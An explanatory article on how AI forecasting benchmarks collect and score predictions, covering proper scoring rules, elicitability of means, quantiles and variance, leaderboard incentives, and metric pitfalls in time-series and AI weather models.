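# What AI Forecasting Benchmarks Reward: Scoring Rules, Elicitability and Leaderboard Incentives

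## How AI forecasts are collected, scored and ranked

An AI forecasting benchmark tests how well AI systems predict events. Its organisers publish questions about the future, such as whether US core inflation will be above 3% next month or whether OpenAI will file for a stock-market listing before 15 March 2026. Developers submit their systems' answers. Once the outcomes are known, the organisers score the answers and publish a ranking.

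Most AI tests have answers that already exist and can leak into a model's training data. Questions about events that have not yet happened avoid this problem. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) built *ForecastBench* entirely from such questions, citing the risk of leakage and developers' financial incentive to exaggerate their models' accuracy. But developers still choose which number to submit, and the one that ranks best need not be the one their system produced. Whether it is depends on the organisers' choices, including the scoring formula and prize money.

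### One question from start to finish

Suppose an AI system reads the news about the OpenAI question, which was part of a spring 2026 tournament, and concludes that there is a 70% chance of a filing in time. That 70% is a probability forecast, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the event is. It is also the forecaster's belief, which in forecasting theory means only the probability the forecaster would give if the answer had no consequences for it. The probability the developer submits is called the report, and it can differ from the belief.

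In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus gave its own tournament bots a prompt that tells the model it is a professional forecaster in a job interview. The model must write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario each for No and Yes, then give a probability. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning developers combine several forecasts, adjust the result to correct for past errors, and keep it between a minimum and a maximum. A system whose model arrives at 70% may well submit 66% or 74%. Some of these adjustments make the forecast more accurate, while others may only help in the contest.

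Then OpenAI files or it doesn't. The organisers code the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and apply a scoring rule, a formula that turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. This is the *score* stage. The Brier score squares the distance between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better: a report of 70% gets 0.09 if OpenAI files and 0.49 if it does not. Before the deadline the forecaster cannot know which of these is coming, but can weigh each by its probability. The result is the expected score:

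0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

A forecaster who believes 70% but reports 90% expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. That is worse than the 0.21 expected from reporting 70%, and the same as the score from reporting 50%. Whatever the forecaster believes, reporting that belief gives a better expected score than any other report. A scoring rule with this property is strictly proper.

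A raw score of 0.09 is hard to interpret, because it is poor on a question that everybody found easy and good on one that most forecasters found hard. Organisers therefore usually compare the score with a *reference*, such as the average score of rival forecasters or the score that a prediction market would have got. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price works as a probability. If the market stood at 60% and OpenAI files, the market's Brier score is 0.16, and the system has beaten it by 0.07.

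One question gives almost no evidence of a bot's skill, so organisers combine scores from many questions, and their choice between adding and averaging affects the ranking. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ranked bots by the sum of their scores, because a bot can get a high average by being lucky on a few questions and a sum gives developers a reason to have their bots answer more questions. A bot called winstonBot had an average good enough for the top five, but it answered only 137 of the 297 questions and finished 21st. Preseen-Chestnut came fifth with a higher average than three of the four bots above it.

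The totals determine each forecaster's *rank*, and the rank determines the *prize*, which may be cash or a press release. Each of these stages can change the best report. The forecaster above did best by submitting 70% because only one Brier score was at stake. Suppose instead that a single winner takes all the money and the forecaster is in second place with one question left. They may then need a more extreme forecast than their honest 70% to have a chance of finishing first.

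### Calibration and discrimination

Two different virtues go into a good total, and forecasters can have either without the other.

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability occur. If 70 of 100 questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who answers 70% to every one is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are nearly useless because they don't show which events are more likely. Their average Brier score is 0.21. A second forecaster might give 90% to 60 of the questions, of which 54 resolve Yes, and 40% to the other 40, of which 16 resolve Yes. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better average score, 0.15, because of better discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

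A forecaster can also discriminate well without being well calibrated. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, describe a forecaster who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that does not. This forecaster is on the right side every time but gets a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Strictly proper scores reward both discrimination and calibration, so a developer can sometimes improve a system's score considerably just by making its probabilities more or less extreme after it produces them, without giving it any new information about the world.

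### ForecastBench and FutureEval

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench. As Karger and colleagues designed it, the organisers release new questions every two weeks and give AI teams 24 hours to answer. Some are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. The rest are dataset questions, which software writes from templates and public data series, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least a tenth by a given date. Each dataset question requires up to eight forecasts, for dates between a week and ten years away. Dominus (2026) counted 250 questions of each kind per round in *The Copier Line*, an independent recomputation of the leaderboard. The organisers adjust the Brier score for question difficulty and, as Epoch AI explains, convert it into a Brier Index on which 100%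 is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. Market and dataset questions each supply half of the overall figure, however many of each a forecaster has answered. Dominus found that, for the human experts, 57 market questions therefore weigh as much as 521 dataset questions.

Metaculus runs FutureEval, which includes a model leaderboard and a bot tournament. For the leaderboard, Metaculus gives all the major AI models the same simple prompt on most of its open questions, so that it compares the models and not the people who build on them. In the tournament, outside developers enter their own forecasting programs and compete for $50,000 every four months. A smaller contest, MiniBench, pays $1,000 every two weeks. Professional forecasters whom Metaculus has picked for their record, called Pros, answer around 100 of the tournament's questions each season to provide a human baseline. Metaculus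 hides their forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. On numeric questions, bots submit a whole probability distribution.

FutureEval's scores start from the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better. Metaculus calculates the peer score by subtracting the average log score of the other forecasters on the question and multiplying the difference by 100. With only one other forecaster, who reports 60%, our 70% report earns 15.4 points if OpenAI files and loses 28.8 if it does not.

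Other live benchmarks reward correct answers or trading profits. FutureX, which *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) uses as a test, poses weekly single-choice, multi-answer and open-ended questions and marks a model's answers, not its probabilities. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of six AI models $10,000 to trade on real prediction markets and ranked them by the value of their accounts. The "average return" in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) is the profit from betting a dollar per question on whichever side is underpriced according to the model's forecast. If the market price is 60%, forecasts of 70% and 99% lead to the same bet and the same return.

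### How close the top is

While people were far ahead of machines, or one machine far ahead of the rest, these choices were mostly a matter for specialists, because any sensible score gave the same order. That has stopped being true. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts AI forecasters level with or ahead of the best humans on traditional questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised systems. In the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, found bots in first, fourth and fifth place on 20 August. (De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, Preseen.)

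ForecastBench's human baseline is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reported that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them (p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p-values around 0.15). Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. By 11 August it led them on those questions by 76.6 to 75.6 on the Brier Index, according to Dominus.

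The institute acknowledges that this comparison is weakened by its having last polled the superforecasters in 2024. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* emphasizes this weakness. The superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024, the AI models are answering different ones now, and only a statistical adjustment connects the two. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake, but the objection is fair. It seriously weakens any claim that one side is ahead by a point, but matters less for the looser claim that the two are close, because FutureEval reaches the same result without the extrapolation.

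On Metaculus, Pros and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten Pros with a team of the ten best bots on 99 shared questions from the spring 2026 round. The bots finished 1.25 points per question behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025 they were 20 points behind. The newest figures, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), put the gap at 0.26 points (p = 0.935). On a yes/no question, that is roughly the advantage of forecasting 70.2% instead of 70% for something that then happened.

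How the Pros and bots compare depends on how the results are counted. The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average scores were nearly level. Counting only the questions won would have given the Pros a comfortable victory. Ranking individuals instead of teams also favours the Pros, who took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer. In the summer round, a team of all 274 bots trailed the Pros by 12 points, while the team of ten bots nearly matched them.

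The bots' scores are just as close, and the bots are competing for money. GreeneiBot2 won the spring tournament with 5,442 points to Preseen-Atlas's 5,293. Their averages per question differed by about two-thirds of a point, and each average has a margin of error of around four points. Small changes to forecasts can matter when scores are this close. Compared with submitting its model's estimate of 70%, a bot that submits 75% gains 6.9 points if the event happens and loses 18.2 if it does not. Nine such losses among the 288 questions GreeneiBot2 answered would have cost it first place.

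## Which properties of a belief a score can reward

The OpenAI question asked for the probability of one event. Many benchmark questions ask for a quantity, such as next month's inflation rate. A forecaster's belief about a quantity is a probability distribution over its possible values. If the organisers want a single number, the forecaster must choose one to represent the distribution. The scoring rule settles this choice, which the instruction to "predict the inflation rate" leaves open.

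Suppose a forecaster is asked how many days a rail strike will last, and gives a 40% probability to 1 day and 20% each to 3, 10 and 15 days. The mean, or probability-weighted average, is 6 days, which the forecaster thinks impossible. The median is 3 days, because at least half of the probability lies at or below 3 and at least half at or above it. The mode, or most likely value, is 1 day. All three are honest summaries of the same belief.

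### Functionals and elicitability

Statisticians call a property like this a functional, meaning a rule T that assigns a value T(F) to each probability distribution F. Means, medians, modes and quantiles are functionals. The 75% quantile is the value that the outcome has a 75% chance of not exceeding.

Now let S(x, y) be the penalty for reporting x when the outcome turns out to be y, so that lower is better. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls such a score consistent for the functional T if a forecaster can never do better, on expectation, than to report T(F):

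E_F[S(T(F), Y)] ≤ E_F[S(x, Y)] for every report x and every belief F

Here Y is the outcome, and E_F is the average over outcomes according to the belief F. The score is strictly consistent if the two sides are equal only when x is T(F), which makes T(F) the unique best report. A functional is elicitable if it has a strictly consistent score. Gneiting traces the idea to Kent Osband's 1985 doctoral thesis, and the word "elicitable" to a 2008 paper by Lambert, Pennock and Shoham.

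The words "every belief" matter because different scores can reward different numbers when beliefs are lopsided, as they are about strikes, epidemics and company revenues. When a belief is symmetric with a single peak, its mean, median and mode coincide, and any penalty that grows with the size of the error and treats overestimates and underestimates alike rewards all three.

### One belief, four best reports

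This table shows the expected penalty for several reports about the strike under four common scores, with each score's lowest penalty in bold.

| Report | Squared error | Absolute error | Pinball loss (75%) | Right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day (mode) | 56.2 | 5.0 | 3.75 | **0.6** |
| 3 days (median) | 40.2 | **4.6** | 3.05 | 0.8 |
| 6 days (mean) | **31.2** | 5.2 | 2.60 | 1.0 |
| 10 days (75% quantile) | 47.2 | 6.0 | **2.00** | 0.8 |
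| 15 days | 112.2 | 9.0 | 2.25 | 0.8 |

The expected squared error equals the variance of the belief, here 31.2, plus the squared distance between the report and the mean. The report affects only the distance, so the forecaster minimizes the expected error by reporting the mean, 6.

The pinball loss penalises overshooting and undershooting at different rates. In the 75% version, the penalty is 0.75 for each day by which the strike outlasts the report and 0.25 for each day by which the report exceeds the strike. Suppose a forecaster is considering raising the report from 3 days to 10. The strike has a 40% chance of lasting at least 10 days, so each extra day reduces the expected penalty by 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. It has a 60% chance of lasting 3 days or fewer, so each extra day also adds 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. Raising the report therefore improves the expected score until the probability of overshooting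 reaches 75%, which happens at 10 days. Organisers can elicit any quantile by changing the two weights. If both weights are 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error and the best report is the median.

Right-or-wrong scoring gives a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, so the best report is the most likely value. FutureX scores its single-choice questions this way. For a quantity that can take any value, organisers have to allow some tolerance, because nobody will predict the exact figure. Gneiting notes that with a tolerance of c on either side, the best report is the midpoint of the interval of width 2c that contains the most probability, which may not be the mode.

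A mismatch between the report and the score can make an expert score worse than someone who gives the same forecast every day. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price by three forecasters. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and reported the true mean every day, an "optimist" always said 5, and a "pessimist" always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist had the lowest relative error, which is the error as a fraction of the forecast (0.87 against the statistician's 0.97).

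The statistician reported the mean, but absolute error rewards the median, which was less than half the mean because the prices were so skewed. A fourth forecaster, with the same knowledge of the prices as the statistician, chose the best report for each score and beat everyone on absolute error (0.86) and relative error (0.75). The whole gap between the two came from knowing which score would be used.

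Gneiting therefore argues that organisers should either announce the score in advance, or name the functional they want and use a score that is consistent for it. Some organisations do neither. The US Census Bureau, for example, planned to test its population estimates against the 2010 census using both root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. Different reports minimise the two measures, and Gneiting called minimising both "an impossible task".

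### The mixture test

Organisers who want to know how uncertain a forecaster is might ask for the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. A test from Osband's thesis shows that if they ask for the variance alone, no score can reward forecasters for reporting it honestly.

The test uses mixtures of beliefs. Suppose a forecaster would hold belief F about the strike if the government refused to negotiate and belief G if it agreed. If the forecaster gives negotiations a probability of w, their overall belief M is a mixture of F and G. An elicitable functional that has the same value t for F and for G must also have the value t for M. Statisticians call this property convex level sets.

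The proof takes a few lines. Let S be a strictly consistent score for the functional. The expected penalty for any report x under the mixture is the weighted average of its expected penalties under the two beliefs:

E_M[S(x, Y)] = (1 − w) × E_F[S(x, Y)] + w × E_G[S(x, Y)]

The report t has a lower expected penalty than any other report under both F and G. It therefore minimizes both terms on the right, which makes it the unique best report under M. Because S is strictly consistent, the best report under M is the functional's value for M, so that value must be t.

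The mean passes this test, since mixing two distributions with a mean of 6 gives another with a mean of 6. The variance fails it. Suppose F puts equal probability on 1 day and 3 days, and G puts equal probability on 11 days and 13 days. Each has a variance of 1. An even mixture of the two has a mean of 7 and a variance of (36 + 16 + 16 + 36) / 4 = 26. If a score rewarded honest reports of variance, the single best report for a forecaster with this mixed belief would have to be both 1 and 26, which is impossible.

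Expected shortfall, a popular risk measure in finance, also fails. It is the average outcome in the worst cases, such as the longest 20% of strikes. Suppose one belief gives 80% to 1 day, 10% to 4 days and 10% to 20 days, and another gives 80% to 8 days and 20% to 12 days. The worst 20% averages 12 days under both. In an even mixture of the two, the worst 20% consists of a 5% chance of 20 days, a 10% chance of 12 days and a 5% chance of 8 days, which average 13 days. Gneiting gave a general version of this example and concluded that it was unclear how to compare forecasts of expected shortfall.

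A functional can pass the test and still not be elicitable. The mode passes, because if two distributions peak at the same value, so does any mixture of them. But Fissler and Ziegel's *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) lists the mode among the functionals that are not elicitable, citing a proof by Heinrich. (The mode is elicitable for the strike, which has only a few possible lengths, so organisers can check for an exact match.) According to *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017), passing the test is enough for single-number functionals that meet certain regularity conditions, such as changing smoothly as the belief changes. The mode does not change smoothly, because when a distribution has two peaks of almost equal height, a tiny shift in probability can move the mode from one to the other.

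### Asking for two numbers at once

Organisers can elicit the variance if they also ask for the mean. The two beliefs in the counterexample both had a variance of 1, but their means were 2 and 12. The answers are now the pairs (2, 1) and (12, 1), which differ, so the test no longer requires the mixture to match them.

Fissler and Ziegel's proof that the pair is elicitable uses a change of variables. A score can reward the average of Y² just as squared error rewards the average of Y, because both are means. The sum of the two scores is best when the forecaster reports both averages honestly. For the strike belief, the average of Y² is 67.2 and the average of Y is 6. The variance is the average of Y² minus the square of the mean, so it is 67.2 − 36 = 31.2. Since the mean and variance determine the two averages, and vice versa, organisers can ask for the mean and variance, convert them to the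 two averages, and apply the same scores.

Some plausible formulas for scoring two numbers fail. One that statisticians have used to choose between models adds the squared error to the model's reported variance. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that this rewards false certainty. In the strike example, a forecaster who reports 6 days has an expected penalty of 31.2 plus the reported variance, and so minimizes the penalty by reporting a variance of zero.

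A score by Dawid and Sebastiani, covered in the survey *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), avoids this problem. It divides the squared error by the reported variance and adds the logarithm of the reported variance. Reporting a smaller variance increases the penalty for errors but reduces the logarithm. If the reported mean is 6 and the true variance is 31.2, the expected penalty is 4.44 for a reported variance of 31.2, 5.42 for 10 and 4.92 for 100.

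Expected shortfall is harder, because no change of variables turns it into a set of ordinary means. A proposition in Osband's thesis would have ruled out a solution, and Frongillo and Kash conjectured in 2015 that only changes of variables could work. Fissler and Ziegel refuted both by proving that expected shortfall is elicitable together with the quantile that marks where the worst cases begin, under mild conditions, including that the quantile is unique.

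The quantile helps because, once it is fixed, expected shortfall can be calculated from a mean. In the mixed belief above, the worst 20% of strikes begin at 8 days. If we count shorter strikes as zero, the average excess over 8 days is 1 day, so the expected shortfall is 8 + 1 / 0.2 = 13 days. A score can reward accurate reports of a mean, but it also has to stop forecasters from misreporting the quantile to make the shortfall easier to predict. If the organisers just added the pinball loss to a squared error for the shortfall, a forecaster could often gain by overstating the quantile, since fewer strikes would then exceed it and the excess would vary less. Fissler and Ziegel's score combines the two reports so that overstating the quantile does not improve the expected score.

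Another approach is to score each forecast against several outcomes. *Higher-order Gini indices* (2025) studies this weaker form of elicitability, called multi-observation elicitability. If organisers could observe two strikes whose lengths were drawn independently from the same distribution, half the squared difference between the lengths would equal the variance on average, so they could score a variance report directly. This is useful for repeated processes, such as daily returns on a share, when the observations can reasonably be treated as independent draws. It doesn't help with a question about one particular strike, which happens only once.

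### Yes/no events

Organisers can avoid choosing a functional by asking for the whole distribution, as Metaculus does with numeric questions. The scoring rule then compares the reported distribution with the outcome. As with the Brier score, a strictly proper rule makes the honest report the unique best one. Under a merely proper rule, no report beats the honest one, but others may tie with it. Suppose an organiser collects full distributions for the strike but scores them by the squared error of their means. That score is proper but rewards only the mean, so a forecaster who claims to be certain of 6 days expects the same penalty as one who reports all four possibilities.

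With yes/no events this distinction disappears. The whole belief is a single number, p, the probability that the event happens. If the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the mean of the outcome is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. So a score that is strictly consistent for the mean also rewards the whole belief. The squared error of a probability is the Brier score, which is therefore strictly proper. (Absolute error still rewards the median, and on a yes/no question the median is 0 or 1.)

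The Brier score is one of many. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage described all proper scores for events with finitely many outcomes, building on a 1956 result by John McCarthy, who is better known for designing the programming language Lisp. Gneiting and Raftery made the description rigorous. For a yes/no event, it says that every proper score, apart from some irregular cases, comes from a convex function G, one whose graph curves upwards or runs straight but never bends downwards. If the score is a reward, so that higher is better, then a report of p earns:

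- G(p) + (1 − p) × G′(p) if the event happens
- G(p) − p × G′(p) if it does not

G′(p) is the slope of G at p. To see why this works, take a forecaster who believes q but reports p. Weighting the two rewards by q and 1 − q gives an expected reward of

G(p) + (q − p) × G′(p)

This is the height, at q, of the line tangent to the curve at p. A convex curve never falls below its tangent lines, so the expected reward is at most G(q), which is what an honest report earns. If G is strictly convex, meaning its curve has no straight stretches, every dishonest report earns less.

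The Brier score comes from G(p) = −p(1 − p), which gives a reward of −(1 − p)² if the event happens and −p² if it does not. At a belief of 70%, the curve has a height of −0.21, and the tangent drawn at 90% has a height of −0.25. These are the expected Brier scores of 0.21 and 0.25 from the OpenAI example, with the sign reversed because higher is better here. The log score comes from G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

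Conversely, for any proper score, the expected reward G(q) of an honest forecaster who believes q is convex in q. Each possible report gives an expected reward that is a straight line in q, and propriety means that G(q) is the highest of those lines at each q. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex.

Inventing a new strictly proper score is therefore easy. For example, G(p) = p³ is strictly convex between 0 and 1, and it gives a reward of 3p² − 2p³ if the event happens and −2p³ if it does not. A forecaster who believes the event has a 70% chance expects 0.343 from reporting 70%, 0.275 from reporting 50% and 0.243 from reporting 90%. Using p⁴, p⁵ or any other strictly convex function with finite values and slopes also works, so there are infinitely many strictly proper scores, and they are not all rescaled versions of one another. Savage found a similar infinite family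 for the mean of a quantity, which includes squared error. Because so many scores reward honesty, that property is a weak reason to prefer one of them to the others.

### What the theory assumes

All of these results concern a forecaster who wants the best possible expected score. People who are paid according to their score often don't behave this way. Suppose a forecaster believes 70% and receives one dollar minus the Brier score. Suppose also that their satisfaction from money grows with its square root, so each extra cent matters less than the one before. Their best report is then about 65%, because moving towards 50% makes the payment less variable. *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010) describes a literature full of methods for recovering people's beliefs that depend on strong auxiliary assumptions of this sort.

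A developer who enters hundreds of questions in an AI contest might reasonably ignore the risk on any one of them. But when prizes depend on rank, the developer may no longer be trying to maximise the expected score.

The theory also identifies only the best report, so it cannot rank forecasters who all fall short of it. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, so resolving more questions would not remove the disagreement.

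## Absolute error rewards the median

Absolute error is the distance between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 70% has an error of 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it does not. A forecaster who wants to minimize their expected error should almost never report the probability they believe.

### Yes/no questions

Suppose the forecaster believes that the event has probability p and reports f. The error is 1 − f with probability p, and f with probability 1 − p. The expected error is

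p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × f = p + f × (1 − 2p)

For a given belief p, the expected error is a straight line in f. The line slopes down if p is above one half, so the best report is 1, and slopes up if p is below one half, so the best report is 0. If p is exactly one half, the line is flat and every report does equally well. The forecaster who gives OpenAI a 70% chance of filing has an expected error of 0.42 when reporting 70%, 0.34 when reporting 90% and 0.30 when reporting 100%.

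The median is again the best report, so absolute error is consistent for a real property of the belief. On a yes/no question, though, the median only identifies the more likely answer.

Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to the right answer is equivalent to scoring them by absolute error, because that probability is one minus the absolute error. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives this as an example of a score that is not proper. A forecaster who knows that a fair die has a one in six chance of landing on 6 expects a score of 0.72 for forecasting that probability, 0.80 for forecasting 5% and 0.83 for forecasting 0%.

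At least one recent AI benchmark uses this rule, known as linear scoring. *FutureX-Pro* (2026) extends FutureX to finance, retail, public health and natural disasters. Its retail questions ask how many units of a product the shopping site Temu will have sold by a certain date. In one version the model gives a single number, and in two others it gives several numbers with a probability for each. A number earns partial credit if it is within 5% of the truth (for products with under 1,000 sales), and a distribution earns the average credit of its numbers, weighted by their probabilities. A weighted average can't be higher than its highest component, so a model maximizes its expected score by putting 100% on the number with the highest expected credit.

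Most models scored better when they gave probabilities than when they gave a single number, probably because they chose their single numbers badly. *FutureX-Pro* takes the improvement as a sign of strong calibration, but calibration can't be inferred from the score. A well-calibrated model that chose its single number well would, on average, score at least as well with that number alone.

Accuracy discards even more information. It counts a forecast as right if it falls on the correct side of 50%, so forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) tested whether groups of language models forecast better when their members reason differently. One of its two tests was BTF-3, a set of questions about past events that models answer using a frozen copy of the web. The study converted the models' probabilities into yes/no answers at 50%, which suited its method of combining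 models by majority vote. BTF-3 normally uses the Brier score for these questions, according to Epoch AI. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends accuracy only as a sanity check and never as the main measure on yes/no questions.

Three forecasters with the same information illustrate what these scores don't show. The calibrated forecaster gave 90% to 60 questions, of which 54 resolved Yes, and 40% to another 40, of which 16 did. The other two report the same information differently.

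| Reports on the two groups | Absolute error | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 40% (calibrated) | 0.30 | 78% | **0.15** |
| 100% and 0% | **0.22** | 78% | 0.22 |
| 51% and 49% | 0.49 | 78% | 0.24 |

All three forecasters have the same accuracy. The second has the lowest absolute error, despite calling 40 events impossible when 16 of them happened.

### Numbers

The median is a much more sensible target on numeric questions. In the strike example it is 3 days, which an organiser could reasonably ask for as a typical figure. But it is the wrong figure for estimating a total. A rail company that expects five such strikes should plan for 30 lost days, which is five times the mean of 6, while five times the median is only 15.

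Few live benchmarks that ask for a single number use plain absolute or squared error to score it. FutureX, which was still running weekly rounds in September 2026, gives 70% of its overall weight to open-ended questions. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), whose agents produce probabilities, left these questions out of its main comparison. If the answer is a ranked list, such as the ten highest-grossing films, FutureX gives full marks for the exact order and otherwise 0.8 times the share of correct entries, so a list of the right ten films scores 0.8 whether two are swapped or all are out of order.

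For a number, FutureX's original 2025 formula was

score = max(0, 1 − ((x − y) / σ)²)

where x is the forecast, y is the outcome and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity over the previous seven days. This is squared error with a cut-off. Any error larger than σ scores zero, so a forecaster has no reason to care about outcomes that are out of reach. If the strike forecaster faced this formula with a cut-off of 20 days, every possible outcome would be within reach and the best report would be the mean, 6 days. With a cut-off of 3 days, the best report would be about 1.7 days, because the forecaster would give up on the 10-day and 15-day strikes and aim between the two short ones. The formula rewards something close to the mean when σ is large compared with the forecaster's uncertainty, and something close to the mode when σ is small.

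*FutureWorld* (2026), a live environment for training forecasting agents on real outcomes, uses a similar formula with a cut-off of three standard deviations. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* describes the scoring in detail, and 101 of the 216 questions in its comparison were numeric. The standard deviation covers the last seven values and the outcome itself, so a surprising outcome increases it and reduces the penalty for missing that outcome. If a quantity stays flat for a week and then jumps, a forecaster who predicted no change scores 0.11 however big the jump.

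FutureWorld's choice questions can reward a forecaster for choosing two options when only one is correct. They are scored by F1, which is twice the number of correct options chosen, divided by the number of options chosen plus the total number of correct options. Suppose one option is correct, and a forecaster gives 40% to A and 35% to B. Choosing A alone has an expected score of 0.40, but choosing both has an expected score of 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.50. On yes/no questions, choosing both answers would guarantee 0.67, but FutureWorld prevents this by giving such responses zero.

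Financial benchmarks tend to use percentage errors, which put large and small companies on the same scale. FutureX-Pro starts at 100 points and deducts 20 for each 1% of error in a stock-market forecast, so an error of 5% or more scores zero. In late 2025 the best model, GPT-5-high, averaged 46 on forecasts for a single day. *FinForesight* (2026), which tests research agents on past financial events, scores a forecast of a company's reported figures as one minus the relative error, |x − y| / |y|, with a minimum of −1.

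Percentage errors favour low forecasts because the outcome is in the denominator. A forecast of zero is always wrong by exactly 100%, but the percentage error of a forecast that is too high has no limit. Gneiting notes that absolute percentage error tends to reward severe underforecasts. Under FinForesight's formula, the strike forecaster expects a score of 0.50 from reporting 1 day, −0.10 from the median and −0.20 from the mean. A forecast of no strike would score exactly zero, which also beats the median and the mean. The bias is slight for a figure that analysts can predict to within a few percent, such as a large company's revenue, but it could be serious for profits that might come out close to zero.

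*FinForesight* uses the Brier score for forecasts of whether a share price will rise, so the benchmark rewards honest probabilities on those questions but low guesses on another kind.

### Scaled errors in time-series benchmarks

Benchmarks for time-series models, which extend a sequence of past values such as hourly electricity demand, need a common scale too. Many of them use the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE:

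MASE = (average of |y − x| over the forecast period) / (average of |y(t) − y(t − m)| over the past data)

Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a forecast's average absolute error by the average absolute error of past forecasts that repeated the value from one season earlier. The outcome being forecast can't affect this denominator, so the best report is still the median. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) uses MASE as its main measure of point accuracy in a test of Google's TimesFM-3 model. According to *This Time is Different* (2025), the GIFT-Eval benchmark uses MASE alongside the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which judges the whole forecast distribution.

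On some data the median contains almost no information. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, tested four versions of the Chronos forecasting model on daily records from US rain gauges. About 73% of the days were dry, so the median forecast was zero on most days. The smallest version, with 20 million parameters, had the same MASE as each larger version on 97.3% to 99.2% of the series. The 46-million-parameter version's average MASE was 0.6398, the same as for a forecast of zero rain every day.

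The models were right to predict a median of zero, and MASE could not reward a model for correctly putting tomorrow's chance of rain at 45% rather than 5%. Yang and colleagues found that a score based on nine quantiles also barely changed, so they used the models' own training loss instead. They advise checking that a metric changes when the model does before reporting it.

The choice of metric also changes rankings. In early results from *Impermanent* (2026), a live time-series benchmark, repeating last season's values had an average rank of 5.4 on MASE, ahead of a statistical method called AutoCES at 7.3. On CRPS, AutoCES averaged 6.4 and repeating last season's values averaged 9.5, behind even a forecast based on the historical average, which it had easily beaten on MASE. Repeating last season's values can estimate the middle of the distribution well but represent the uncertainty around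 it poorly.

Models can rank differently even under two scores for point forecasts. *QuitoBench* (2026) ranked the same models by absolute error and by squared error, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. The best model and the worst few kept their places, but some in the middle moved by up to three positions, so a developer could claim a higher rank just by choosing which score to report.

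### Why AI weather forecasts are blurry

Squared error causes problems too, as weather forecasting shows. Modern AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, usually by minimising the mean squared error of their forecasts, so the best forecast to report is the mean. Suppose the data show that a storm is coming but not where it will hit. The average of all the possible storms is a wide area of moderately strong wind, which is weather that would never occur, just as the strike could never have lasted 6 days.

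A misplaced storm also counts twice against a forecast, once where the storm occurred and once where the forecast put it. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) calculates that the penalty for misplacing a thunderstorm system by 50 km is well over a thousand times as large as the penalty for misplacing a planet-sized atmospheric wave by the same distance. A model scores better by weakening small features or leaving them out.

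Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show how far the toning down should go. Suppose that the real weather varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast varies with a standard deviation of s and has a correlation of ρ with the truth. The expected squared error is

s² + 1 − 2sρ

which is lowest when s = ρ. If the correlation is 0.6, a forecast with realistic variability has an expected error of 0.80, and one with only 60% of that variability has 0.64. The less predictable a feature is, the more a model gains by flattening it.

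Subich and colleagues saw this happen while training a version of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. For temperature patterns about 400 km across, the model's variability closely followed its correlation with the truth. Three and a half days ahead, the finished GraphCast underestimated the strength of winter storm Eunice, which hit Europe in February 2022.

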